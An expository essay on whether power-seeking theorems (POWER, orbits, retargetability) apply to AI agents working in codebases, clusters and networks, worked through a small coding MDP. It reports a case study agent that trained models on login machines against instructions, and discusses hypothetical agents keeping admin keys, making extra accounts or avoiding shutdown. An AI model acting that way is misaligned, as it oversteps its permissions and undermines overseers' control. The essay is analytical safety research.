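# Do power-seeking theorems apply to AI agents working in codebases, clusters and networks?

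## The claim and the agents it is applied to

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what the best plans for many different goals have in common. They usually show that, in simplified models of decision-making with a certain structure, the best actions for most goals are those that keep more futures within reach. An agent that switches off for good has only one future left, so for most goals it does better to stay on. Theorists have used these results to support an older worry in AI safety, that a capable AI system would have reason to protect itself and gather resources whatever its task.

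The main series of theorems began in 2019. Since then, language models have become agents that edit code, submit jobs to shared computers and log in to remote machines, often with little supervision. They handle computing power, passwords and running processes, which are what the older worry is about. But nobody built the models in the theorems to describe a software repository. Whether the results apply to these agents depends less on the mathematics, which is sound, than on how one represents a repository or a cluster as the kind of model the theorems require.

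### The informal thesis

The worry goes back to *The Basic AI Drives*, in which Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The simplest case is a robot that has the goal of playing good chess and no separate wish to survive. Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that such a robot should still try to stay on, because it plays no chess when it is off.

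The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this as the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is a means to a final goal, as money is for most people. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates include self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He adds two qualifications. An agent that can't easily get resources, or turn them into something useful, may often find that acquiring them isn't worth the effort. And software that can duplicate itself need not place much value on any particular running copy. Both qualifications matter more for a program in a data centre than for a chess robot.

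Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into a premise and a conclusion. The premise, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain means would help with many goals. The conclusion, which he calls Goal Pursuit, is that many agents will actually pursue those means, and it is harder to establish. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Competing concerns may similarly restrain an agent with several goals, but not an agent with one goal and nothing else to weigh against it.

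For years, the case that AI agents would tend to seek power rested on examples and intuition. Some readers found it obvious, while others thought it projected human appetites onto machines. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, described the existing arguments as "primarily philosophical" and set out to supply the mathematics. Their model divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a stock of resources that unlock actions. Extra resources therefore never leave the agent worse off, and an agent that is indifferent to a region still has reason to take resources from it whenever doing so yields more than it uses up. They concluded that this supported Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims, at least insofar as such simple models apply to reality. A sceptic could fairly reply that the model comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the only role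 of resources in it is to make more actions available.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) starts from fewer assumptions. Its model has no resources, only situations and the moves between them, and the tendency to keep options open follows from how the situations are connected. Most later power-seeking theorems build on this paper.

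### Decision processes

The models are Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of moving to each state next. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A laptop with a pending system update can be modelled in one-hour steps with four states: *old* (running the old version), *installing*, *new* and *broken*. In *old*, the laptop can wait, which changes nothing, or install. Installation takes one hour and ends in *new* nine times out of ten and in *broken* otherwise. In *new*, the laptop can stay or roll back to *old*. *Old*, *new* and *broken* are all lasting states, meaning that the laptop can remain in them forever, but only *broken* is a terminal state, which it cannot leave.

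A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as "always wait" or "install, then stay put". To compare policies one needs a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. Suppose an hour in *old* is worth 0.6, an hour in *new* is worth 1, and the other two states are worth nothing. One also needs a discount rate, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much later reward counts: a reward that arrives t hours from now counts γ^t times its face value. Starting from *old*, the two policies are then worth

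- always wait: 0.6 + 0.6γ + 0.6γ² + … = 0.6/(1 − γ)
- install, then stay put: 0.6 + 0 + 0.9(γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.6 + 0.9γ²/(1 − γ)

A policy is optimal if no other policy does better. Installing is worth more than waiting when the discount factor γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.5, waiting is worth 1.2 and installing is worth 1.05. At γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 6 and installing is worth 7.89.

That arithmetic needed a particular reward function. Turner and colleagues instead hold the states, actions and chances fixed and ask what optimal policies look like as the reward function varies. A reward function that gives 1 for *broken* and 0 for every other state counts like any other, and it makes it optimal to install, roll back and install again until the laptop fails. To compare states across all these reward functions, they define POWER, which is roughly how well an agent can do on average from a given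 state. Their "most" refers to the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the states.

### What agents send and receive

A computing agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this loop for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The model itself only produces text, but tools let some of that text run other programs, and the model uses each result to choose its next step. If a user types "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

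In a codebase, the two basic actions are the file edit and the shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system to run something. Anthropic's reference page for the tools describes simple versions of both. An edit specifies the text to remove and the text to replace it with. The old text must appear in the file exactly as written, and only once unless the agent asks to replace every occurrence. Each shell command runs in a separate process, so an environment variable set by one command is not available to the next.

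The agent also receives results as text, and often gets only part of them. Claude Code reads back at most 30,000 characters of a command's output by default, and a long successful result arrives as a file path with a preview. An agent that hands part of the work to a second agent normally gets back only the final result. On Linux, a user can also cap the memory that commands may use. If commands exceed the cap, the operating system kills one of them, but the result includes no mention of the cap, so the agent has to work out why the process died.

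On a cluster, an agent shares a pool of machines with other people, and a program called a scheduler decides whose work runs when. To submit a job, the agent specifies how many processor cores and GPUs, how much memory and how much time it needs. The job then waits in a queue. Its place there depends partly on a fair-share score for the whole research group, so what everyone else is doing affects the outcome of the agent's action.

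*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) reports logs from a Harvard cluster with about 2,000 GPUs, covering 7 July to 1 August 2026. The 19.5% of users who ran coding agents accounted for 55.8% of job submissions and 42.7% of GPU-hours. A typical agent submits a trial job, inspects the output, cancels, revises and resubmits. The median time to resubmit was 16.3 minutes for agents and 30.1 for humans, though some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of users. A quota on such a cluster formally belongs to a person, and the agents worked under their users' own accounts, through the same shell, file system and scheduler. Zheng and colleagues therefore had to infer from the program that launched a command whether a human or an agent had issued it.

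The case study *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows one agent through many such cycles. The agent changed code or settings in under a minute, submitted the job in seconds and then ended its turn, so it was not running while the job waited in the queue. A per-user limit held its large jobs to two GPUs. Getting past such a limit usually means asking an administrator, who decides whether to allow it. The researchers had also told the agent not to train models on the login machines. It did so anyway at least once, and they added a script that rejects such commands. In MDP terms, the script removed an action that the instruction had left available.

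On a network, the actions are logins and API calls. A login sends a credential (a password, key or token that proves the sender is allowed in) and returns a prompt on the remote machine or a refusal. An API call sends a structured request to another program and returns a status code with some data. These replies leave a lot out. A refusal can mean an expired key, a wrong user name or a blocked address, and a success may not show when the key will expire or who else holds a copy.

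In all three settings, the agent acts by producing text and observes only part of the state. Researchers who train such agents usually model this as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives some function of the state instead of the state itself. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write the observation as o = O(s), where s is the full state of the world. They distinguish ordinary text from tool calls, since only a tool call can change anything outside the conversation. The agent is rewarded for completing the task and sometimes, in smaller amounts, for progress such as passing a unit test.

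*EnvRL* (2026) also calls its setting a partially observable MDP, but it uses the state's symbol for the observation and lets the agent's choice depend on the whole history of observations and actions. The history matters because the latest observation can leave out information that affects what happens next. Suppose the last thing on the screen is a list of file names, and whether the next test run passes depends on edits made twenty commands ago. The list doesn't show those edits, so it can't serve as a state in the MDP sense. The software doesn't determine what counts as the state, so whoever models the agent has to choose.

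### From a theorem to a prediction

Suppose an agent has finished moving a database and still holds the administrator key it needed for the job. Someone who relies on the theorems might reason as follows.

1. In a finite MDP with the right structure, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.
2. The database, the network and the agent's access to them form such an MDP, and the key leads to states that the agent could not otherwise reach.
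3. The agent's goal is like most of those reward functions, and the agent pursues it well enough for optimal policies to be a guide.
4. Therefore the agent will keep credentials it no longer needs.

Only the theorem at the top has a proof. Turner and colleagues write that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They point out that many real tasks are partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, and both are true of a language model reading truncated command output. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, but the idea closest to the database case, that agents who care about the long run will accumulate resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture in their paper.

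The theorem's conclusions about a real system depend heavily on how that system is modeled as an MDP. The requirement that the MDP be finite is not a major obstacle, since a computer has finite memory. Getting its structure right is harder. If an administrator will reissue an access key on request, deleting the key removes few options, and a model that treats deletion as permanent gives the wrong answer for that network. The theorem doesn't help in choosing between that model and one that allows the key to be reissued.

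The assumption about goals is open to doubt for a different reason. Counting reward functions is not the same as estimating which one an agent will have, and Turner and colleagues grant that designers usually try to specify a good one. They reply that a reward function that avoids bad incentives may be hard to find. That is plausible, but checking it requires studying how agents are designed and trained.

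Even if the argument so far holds, there is reason to doubt a prediction as specific as "will keep the key". Bostrom warned that we can predict that an agent will pursue convergent means, but "not the specific actions" it will take to secure them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to playing a far stronger chess program, where you can foresee who will win but not the next move. An agent with reason to keep its access to the database could hold on to the key, create a second account, or leave a note on how to ask for a new key. An auditor who checks only for leftover keys would miss the second account and the note.

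## How the theorems work, on a small coding example

A model with ten states is enough to show how the theorems compare two actions, and small enough to solve by hand.

Suppose a coding agent has just opened a session on a repository. In the start state, S, it can take three actions:

- *Exit* leads to E, a closed session.
- *Read* leads to R, where the agent can look at the files but not change them. From R it moves to R1 or R2, which stand for two reports it could leave behind.
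- *Write* leads to W, where the agent can edit one file. From W it moves to W1, W2, W3 or W4, which stand for four versions of that file.

The agent can't undo anything. E, the two reports and the four versions of the file are lasting states, which the agent never leaves once it reaches them. It only passes through S, R and W. Having two reports and four versions is a modelling choice, and every number calculated from the model depends on it.

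### Visit distributions

Turner and colleagues describe a possible future by its visit distribution, which records how long the agent spends in each state, with later time counting for less. If the agent reads first and then leaves report R1, it spends one step in S, one step in R and all later steps in R1. These count for 1, γ and γ²/(1 − γ), or 1, 0.9 and 8.1 at γ = 0.9. The counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ). If moves are uncertain, each step counts toward a state in proportion to the chance that the agent is there at that time. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the state's count times its reward.

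F(s) is the set of visit distributions available from a state s. In the example model, F(S) has seven members, one for each lasting state. F(E) has one, F(R) has two and F(W) has four.

The theorems can ignore any visit distribution that no reward function makes the single best option. Turner and colleagues call these distributions dominated. For example, if the agent could switch back and forth between the two reports forever, that extra future would be dominated, because the agent would do at least as well by settling on whichever report has the higher reward. All seven futures in the example model are undominated, because each is the single best option for a reward function that gives 1 to its lasting state and 0 to everything else.

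### POWER

An agent in W seems better placed than an agent in R, whatever it wants to leave behind. POWER puts a number on this. Let r be a reward function and let V*(s, γ) be the most that any policy can earn under r when it starts from s. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − r(s)],

where the average runs over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting r(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over all future steps into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

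Take independent rewards, with each state's reward drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. From W, the best policy earns r(W) now and then the highest of the four rewards r(W1) to r(W4) for ever, so

V*(W, γ) = r(W) + (γ/(1 − γ)) × max(r(W1), r(W2), r(W3), r(W4)).

The subtraction and the rescaling leave only the maximum. The largest of n such draws is n/(n + 1) on average, so POWER is 4/5 at W, 2/3 at R and 1/2 at E. The discount rate cancels out of all three in this model.

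At the start state, POWER approaches 7/8 as γ approaches 1, because all seven lasting states are still within reach. Every action therefore leaves the agent with less POWER. Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. By this definition, *write* seeks more POWER than *read*, although it only gives up fewer options. In everyday use, "seeking power" suggests ending up with more power than one started with, which the definition doesn't require.

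The ranking also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the reward is certain to be 1 in E and 0 everywhere else, POWER is 1 at E and 0 at W.

### How often each action is optimal

Optimality probability is a separate quantity. It is the chance that a given action is optimal for a randomly drawn reward function. As γ approaches 1, the few steps the agent spends in S, R or W stop mattering, and the best action is whichever leads to the lasting state with the highest reward. With independent uniform rewards, each of the seven lasting states is equally likely to be the best.

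| Action | Lasting states still within reach | POWER after the action | Long-run chance of being optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 1 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| Read | 2 | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| Write | 4 | 4/5 | 4/7 |

An agent that cared only about the next step would compare E, R and W themselves, so each action would be optimal a third of the time.

### Orbits, and what "most" means

These figures assume that rewards are independent and uniform. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that holds for any distribution, so they counted the ways of rearranging a reward function. A reward function's orbit is the set of reward functions you can get by reassigning its values among the states.

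A reward function with ten different values has 10! = 3,628,800 members in its orbit. In the long run, *exit* is optimal for 518,400 of them, *read* for 1,036,800 and *write* for 2,073,600. These shares are again 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, whatever the ten values are.

When a reward function gives several states the same value, its orbit is smaller and some actions tie. If one state has reward 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit has ten members. In the long run, *write* is the only optimal action for four of them, *read* for two and *exit* for one. In the other three, the state with reward 1 is S, R or W, where the agent doesn't stay, so all three actions tie.

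Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly satisfy the opposite. Ties don't count for either side. The definition is demanding in that a single orbit with more members on the opposite side breaks the claim, but weak in that an even split is enough. It implies that at least half of every orbit either satisfies the inequality or ties.

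The same definition works for probability distributions over reward functions, with a known reward function as a special case. If the rewards of different states are independent and follow the same distribution, swapping states leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Its orbit then has only one member, so the inequality (or a tie) must hold for that member. This reasoning gives every member of an orbit equal weight, which is an assumption separate from the proofs.

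Two claims that each hold for most reward functions may not hold together for most of them, as Turner and colleagues warn. In the orbit with ten different values, the best report beats the closed session under 2/3 of the reward functions, and the best version of the file beats the best report under 2/3. But only 8/21 of them, or about 38%, produce the full ranking of file, then report, then closed session. For that ranking, the best of all seven lasting states has to be a version of the file, which has a chance of 4/7, and the best of the other three (E, R1 and R2) has to be a report, which has a chance of 2/3.

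### The swap argument

In the simplest sense, as Thorstad explains in his restatement of the theorems, one state offers more options than another if its set of visit distributions includes the other's. We can't use this definition to compare *read* and *write*, because they lead to entirely different states. But the futures after *read* have the same pattern as some of the futures after *write*, with the states renamed.

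Turner and colleagues make this precise with a relabelling that swaps states in pairs. One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if some such relabelling turns the second set into part of the first. Here, swapping R with W, R1 with W1 and R2 with W2 turns the two futures after *read* into two of the four futures after *write*, with the same timing.

The proof that *write* is optimal at least as often as *read* uses this swap. Take any reward function r under which *read* is better than *write*, and let r′ be the same reward function after the swap, so that W gets R's old reward, W1 gets R1's, and so on. Let read(r) be the most the agent can earn under r if it starts by reading, and define the other terms in the same way. Then

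write(r′) ≥ read(r) > write(r) ≥ read(r′).

The left inequality holds because a writing agent under r′ can earn everything a reading agent could earn under r, and can also choose W3 or W4. The middle inequality is the assumption about r. The right one holds because a reading agent under r′ gets the rewards that W, W1 and W2 had under r, which a writing agent under r could already get.

The swap leaves E unchanged, so *exit* is worth the same under r and r′. If *read* is the best of the three actions under r, then *write* is the best under r′. So every reward function that favours *read* has a partner in the same orbit that favours *write*. No two reward functions share a partner, because swapping again recovers the original. Each orbit therefore has at least as many members that favour *write* as members that favour *read*.

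For example, suppose the rewards are 0.9 for R1, 0.4 for R2, and 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 for the four versions of the file. In the long run, *read* is worth 0.9 per step and *write* is worth 0.6. After the swap, the reports have rewards of 0.3 and 0.6, and the file versions have 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, so *write* is now the better action.

The argument doesn't work in reverse. A reward function that gives 1 to W3 and 0 to everything else favours *write*, but the swap leaves it unchanged, so it has no partner that favours *read*.

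### The theorems and their conditions

Turner and colleagues prove several results from this idea, and they need different things from the model.

By Proposition 6.6, if F(s) contains a copy of the undominated part of F(s′), then state s has at least as much POWER as state s′ for most bounded distributions over reward functions, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. The swap above meets this condition for W and R. The proposition's strict version also applies, because W has undominated futures left over after the swap (those that end in W3 and W4). So for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, it is not true that R has at least as much POWER as W for most distributions.

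Proposition 6.9 is about actions. Suppose the visit distributions that begin with action a contain a copy of those that begin with action b. Two conclusions follow, each with its own condition, and both hold at every discount rate:

1. If the agent can't return to the present state after taking b, then a leads to at least as much POWER as b for most bounded distributions.
2. If the agent can reach the states that follow a or b only by taking a or b now (or an action with identical effects), then a is optimal with at least as high a probability as b, for most distributions.

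*Write* and *read* meet both conditions, because the agent never returns to S and no other action leads to the reports or the versions of the file.

*Read* and *exit* don't qualify. A future that begins with *exit* involves two states, S and E, while one that begins with *read* involves three. No relabelling can turn two states into three. One might hope that *read* still wins for most reward functions and that only the proof is missing, but it doesn't. Take a reward function that gives −1 to two states and 0 to the other eight. Its orbit has 45 members, one for each pair of penalised states. At any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1,

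- *exit* is optimal unless E has a penalty, which makes 36 members;
- *read* is optimal unless R has a penalty or both reports do, which makes 35 members.

The margin is only one, but the definition of "most" requires the inequality to hold in every orbit. *Read* is at a disadvantage here because the agent has to pass through R, whereas *exit* takes it straight to its final state. This difference doesn't affect POWER, because the POWER of R leaves out R's own reward. So at every discount rate, R has at least as much POWER as E for most distributions, but it isn't true that *read* is optimal at least as often as *exit* for most distributions.

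Comparing *read* with *exit* requires the long-run result, Theorem 6.13, which depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the limit, so states it merely passes through don't count. Turner and colleagues call each long-run record of these shares a recurrent state distribution. The example model has seven, each with all of the agent's time spent in one lasting state. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run records available from the present state. If D contains a copy of D′, and no other undominated record involves any of the states in D or D′, then policies that maximise average reward per step end up in D at least as often as in D′, for most distributions.

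The conditions hold when D is the two reports, D′ is the closed session, and E is swapped with R1. The remaining records involve only W1 to W4. R2 has no counterpart in D′, so the reverse claim is false. In the orbit with two penalties, *read* is now optimal for 44 members, all except the one in which both reports have a penalty. *Exit* is still optimal for 36.

Corollary 6.14 is the result about shutdown. For any lasting state, if the agent can reach at least one other, then for most distributions the policies with the highest average reward are at least as likely to end up elsewhere as to end up in that state. Such policies therefore tend to avoid E, where the session is closed. But the corollary applies equally to W3, because any one outcome tends to be no more likely than all the others combined. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the middle of a room.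 The corollary implies that the robot will tend not to stay at that spot forever, but it may well cross it. E differs from such a spot only in that the agent can't leave it, so tending not to end up in E means tending not to go there at all.

According to the paper, the symmetries that Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 require are hard to satisfy, and the long-run results should apply to many more environments. The theorems that apply most widely to software agents therefore assume an agent that doesn't prefer to get its reward sooner.

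### More POWER, but optimal less often

Turner and colleagues show with a small counterexample that the best action does not always tend to be the one that keeps the most POWER, so the theorems are not trivially true.

In a coding model with the same numbers, an agent has finished a change and can either save it as a draft or submit it for review. It can keep the draft forever or submit it later. A review ends with the change permanently merged or rejected. The agent can therefore reach three lasting outcomes from the draft state (draft, merged and rejected), but only two from the review state. With independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, POWER is 3/4 at the draft state and 2/3 at the review state.

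Yet saving a draft is optimal only a third of the time, when the agent's best outcome is to keep the draft. The other two thirds of the time, the agent prefers the change merged or rejected, and submitting straight away is optimal because saving a draft first would delay that outcome by one step. The extra option raises the average value of the draft state, but for most reward functions it isn't optimal to go there.

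The two measures agree at what Turner and colleagues call a fork in the road, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The action with the larger set tends to be optimal in the long run and also tends to lead to more POWER. The ten-state model is such a fork. Turner and colleagues consider these forks reasonably common where actions are irreversible. In ordinary software work, though, several routes often lead to the same result. An agent can reach the same commit with or without a draft, a branch or a backup, and the ability to undo steps adds more routes. In such cases, the fact that an action leaves more options is not enough to show that it tends to be optimal.

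### Agents that do not optimise

All the results described so far are about optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the swap argument works if swapping the values in the agent's goal can switch its choice, even if the agent's policy isn't optimal.

Suppose a decision rule takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and assigns a probability to each of two sets of outcomes, A and B. The rule is retargetable from A to B if there is a reassignment that turns every parameter for which A is more likely into one for which B is more likely. It is n-fold retargetable if there are n such reassignments and they never produce the same parameter twice. The theorem is that, for an n-fold retargetable rule, every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as parameters that favour A. This is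 because the reassignments turn each parameter that favours A into n parameters that favour B, and none of these is counted more than once.

In the long run, the example model gives the following ratios:

- *Write* beats *read* by at least 2 to 1. One can swap the two reports with W1 and W2, or with W3 and W4.
- The other six lasting states together beat *exit* by at least 6 to 1, since one can swap E with any of them.

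The earlier paper had left open whether more symmetries mean a stronger tendency, and this showed that they do. In the example model, however, the ratio of 2 to 1 no longer holds in every orbit at discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, because the rewards of R and W then matter too. In the orbit where one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, *write* alone is optimal for five members and *read* alone for three.

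Turner and Tadepalli prove the n-to-1 result for many ways of choosing among outcomes. It covers agents that pick the best of a few random outcomes, take better outcomes with higher probability (Boltzmann rationality), pick at random among all outcomes above some threshold (satisficing), or even pick the worst outcome. More generally, it holds for any rule whose probabilities depend only on the expected rewards of the available outcomes, provided one set contains n copies of the other and the swaps leave the full set of choices unchanged.

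The result is less alarming than it may sound, because it also holds for agents that don't maximise reward. If rewards are independent and uniform, any rule that always picks one of the seven lasting states, using no information about them except their rewards, picks each with probability 1/7. Agents that maximise reward, minimise it or choose among the states at random therefore all exit 1/7 of the time, read 2/7 and write 4/7. These numbers reflect how many lasting states each action can lead to. They don't show that the agent values its options or is good at using them.

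The theorem can also hold when the agent has no tendency either way under most reward assignments. Turner and Tadepalli consider a version of the video game Pac-Man with three outcomes, one of which is death, and reward values of 10, 5 and 0. An agent that is satisfied with any outcome worth at least 3 favours survival under two of the six ways of assigning these values. Under the other four, it is as likely to choose death as survival. The ratio of assignments favouring survival to those favouring death is therefore 2 to 0, which satisfies the theorem.

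A larger restriction is that the agent has to choose among final outcomes rather than single actions. Turner and Tadepalli contrast turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a random destination. An agent that picks one of the three actions in S at random exits a third of the time, however many versions of the file it could produce with *write*. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over single actions less concerning than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful. An agent that exits whatever its parameter is can't be retargeted towards the other actions.

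How retargetable a training method is also depends on its competence. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player needs a key to leave the first room. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, never gets the key, so raising the reward for a sword in another room has no effect on what it learns. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because they can find and reach more outcomes. They present this as speculation about where training is heading, separate from the theorem.

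### Why exact copies are rare

These theorems apply to a model only if a relabelling of its states fits exactly. A relabelling changes only which state each number belongs to, so the numbers themselves must already match. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make this condition hard to meet.

Theorem 6.13 no longer covers *write* and *read* if each attempt to save a version of the file has even a one-in-a-million chance of crashing the session and leaving the agent in E. If the probability of a crash is ε, the long-run record for W1 becomes 1 − ε in W1 and ε in E. The record for R1 is still 1 in R1, and no relabelling can turn that single 1 into two smaller numbers.

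The conclusion can also fail, for example when the reward function gives −1 to one state and 0 to the other nine. If the penalty falls on E, *write* is worth −ε in the long run and *read* is worth 0, so *read* is better. If it falls anywhere else, the two actions tie. *Read* is better for one reward function in this orbit and *write* for none, so it is no longer true that *write* is optimal at least as often for most reward functions. The swap argument would work again if reads crashed the session at exactly the same rate as writes, but not if reads crashed it 1% of the time and writes 5%.

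The average picture, on the other hand, barely changes. With independent uniform rewards, the long-run chance that *write* is optimal is now

(4/7) × (1 − ε + ε²/3).

At a crash rate of 5%, this falls from 57% to about 54%. The chance for *read* rises from 29% to 31%, and the chance for *exit* stays at 1/7. So a small amount of noise removes the guarantee for every orbit but has little effect on the typical case. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know which action is optimal for most ordinary reward functions. But without the guarantee for every orbit, the theorems need assumptions about which reward functions are likely.

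Turner and colleagues left "almost similar" sets of long-run records to future work. Retargetability is in principle a looser requirement, since it is a condition on the agent's choices and not on the environment's structure. But Turner and Tadepalli still rely on exact copies when they apply it to decision processes. The orbit with a single penalty also shows that an optimal agent isn't retargetable from *read* to *write* once writes can crash. A theorem about near-copies would have to allow such exceptions and limit their number.

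Real repositories and clusters depart from an exact copy in several ways, which don't all affect the same theorems. Differences in timing matter only for the results that cover every discount rate. If a job that writes files waits in the queue two steps longer than a job that reads them, the writing job's final state counts for γ⁴/(1 − γ) instead of γ²/(1 − γ), and no relabelling can make the two equal. Such delays don't affect Theorem 6.13, because they don't change the long-run average.

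Shared files cause a different problem, because a colleague's edit might leave the repository as W1 even after the agent has exited. The comparison between *write* and *read* requires that other actions, such as *exit*, cannot lead to the states that *write* or *read* can lead to. If they can, neither Proposition 6.9 nor Theorem 6.13 applies as stated, although *write* may still be optimal more often.

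Other users also keep a system from settling down. On a busy cluster, jobs start and finish and free disk space rises and falls whatever the agent does. A long-run record then lists how often each combination of these conditions occurs. One set of records contains a copy of another only if all these frequencies match. Two actions that change the cluster's load even slightly differently will generally not produce matching frequencies.

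Turner and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that many environments used in reinforcement learning are regular. If a robot can move between three similar rooms, its options in one room are a relabelled version of its options in another. Some computing environments are also regular. Containers started from the same image, with no network access, can be identical in every respect that matters, and so can idle machines of the same model. Suppose an agent must choose between a queue with one such machine and a queue that lets it pick between two others. If the job runs the same way on all three, the second queue contains two copies of the first, and in the long run it wins by at least 2 to 1. But this ratio depends on counting the same output on two different machines as two outcomes, and on giving each machine its own reward.

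## Adding detail to the state: logs, transcripts and extra copies

The ten-state model treats two sessions as the same if they leave the same file behind, whatever the agent typed along the way. Many computing systems also record the steps. A shell stores a history of commands, a version-control system lists the commits, and a server's audit log can include every request, even those the server refused. Adding such a record to the state changes the number of lasting states, although the agent can still do the same things as before.

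A reader of Turner's work who writes under the name Ofer objected that POWER depends on arbitrary decisions about what to put in the state. In Ofer's example, a student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog counts as part of the state, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. The diagram of states then becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. With independent rewards, POWER is the same everywhere in such a tree, so no action leads to more POWER than any other.

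The record has to include the agent's actions. A clock also prevents any state from recurring, but an agent that edits file A and then file B can end up with the same files at the same time as one that edits them in the opposite order. A commit log can likewise fail to distinguish different sequences of actions, because it leaves out whatever the agent tried between commits.

### A log of every command

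Suppose the agent first chooses *exit*, *read* or *write*, then issues one of three commands at each of two further steps. The state is the list of commands so far. After the last command the list no longer changes, so each complete list is a lasting state. If the system is deterministic, the list determines the files' contents, so adding the files to the state creates no new states.

The number of lists that begin with *exit* depends on how the log works. A gateway outside the session might record whatever the agent sends, even after the session closes, or the log might stop when the session does.

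| What the state records | Lasting states after exit, read, write | Long-run chance of being optimal | POWER after each action, as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome only | 1, 2, 4 | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 |
| Every command, even after exit | 9, 9, 9 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 9/10, 9/10, 9/10 |
| Every command until exit | 1, 9, 9 | 1/19, 9/19, 9/19 | 1/2, 9/10, 9/10 |

If the log continues after *exit*, the tie is exact and holds at every discount rate. The futures after *exit* contain a copy of those after *write*, and vice versa. Proposition 6.9 therefore applies in both directions, so in every orbit the number of members that favour *exit* over *write* equals the number that favour *write* over *exit*.

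In this tree, POWER is equal only among states at the same depth, not everywhere. That is enough for Ofer's purpose, since the agent always chooses between states at the same depth. POWER is 27/28 at the start, 9/10 after one command, 3/4 after two and 1/2 at the end. For it to be equal across depths too, the log would have to grow forever. That requires infinitely many states, but Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for finite models.

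If *exit* stops the log, *write* still loses its advantage over *read*, because a refused edit takes up a line in the log just as a successful one does. But the chance that *exit* is optimal falls from 14% to 5%, and the other lasting states together now beat it by at least 18 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. With ten further commands instead of two, *read* and *write* would each lead to 59,049 logs, and *exit* would have a 1 in 118,099 chance of being optimal. This change in bookkeeping therefore removes the theorems' support for the claim that agents tend to prefer write access, but appears to add support for worries about shutdown.

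### Turner's replies

Turner first replied that the person analysing an agent isn't free to choose the model. Whoever builds the agent decides how to encode the state it receives and the actions it sends. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and what it does, these two encodings and the environment's behaviour together determine the MDP.

Turner illustrated this with Pac-Man, where touching a ghost can end the game. He accepted that optimal policies would tend to run into the ghost if the game-over state were really "5 googolplex" different states that look alike, and reward functions could tell them apart. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) But he regarded the existence of these extra states as a factual claim about the agent's encoding, which he thought was false. By the same reasoning, the student's blog belongs in the model only if it is part of the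 state that the agent receives.

Another reader objected that this only moves the choice, since somebody still has to design the interface. Turner agreed that there need not be one correct interface, but he treated the matter as ordinary uncertainty. A forecaster needs beliefs about how the environment behaves, which kinds of agent people will build and which rewards they will give each kind, but doesn't have to choose anything beyond that.

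That is a good answer to a critic who invents states at will, but it doesn't help when the builders really do put a log in the state. Turner had a different reply for that case. He agreed that POWER is equal across an even tree and that no action there tends to be optimal, but he pointed out that rewards that are independent in the original model don't become independent in the larger one.

In the coding example, suppose the reward depends only on the outcome, and the log continues after *exit*. All nine logs that begin with *exit* then get the same reward. Those that begin with *read* share two rewards, and those that begin with *write* share four. The agent is still looking for the best of seven independent rewards, so the chances that it lies behind *exit*, *read* or *write* are again 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, even though there are now 27 final logs. Drawing 27 independent rewards is a very different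 assumption, because it gives different values to two closed sessions that differ only in what the agent typed after they closed.

Reward functions that ignore most of the log are also rare among all possible ones. There are 4,686,825 ways to give a reward of 1 to nine of the 27 final logs and 0 to the rest. Only three of these ways reward exactly the nine logs that begin with a particular command.

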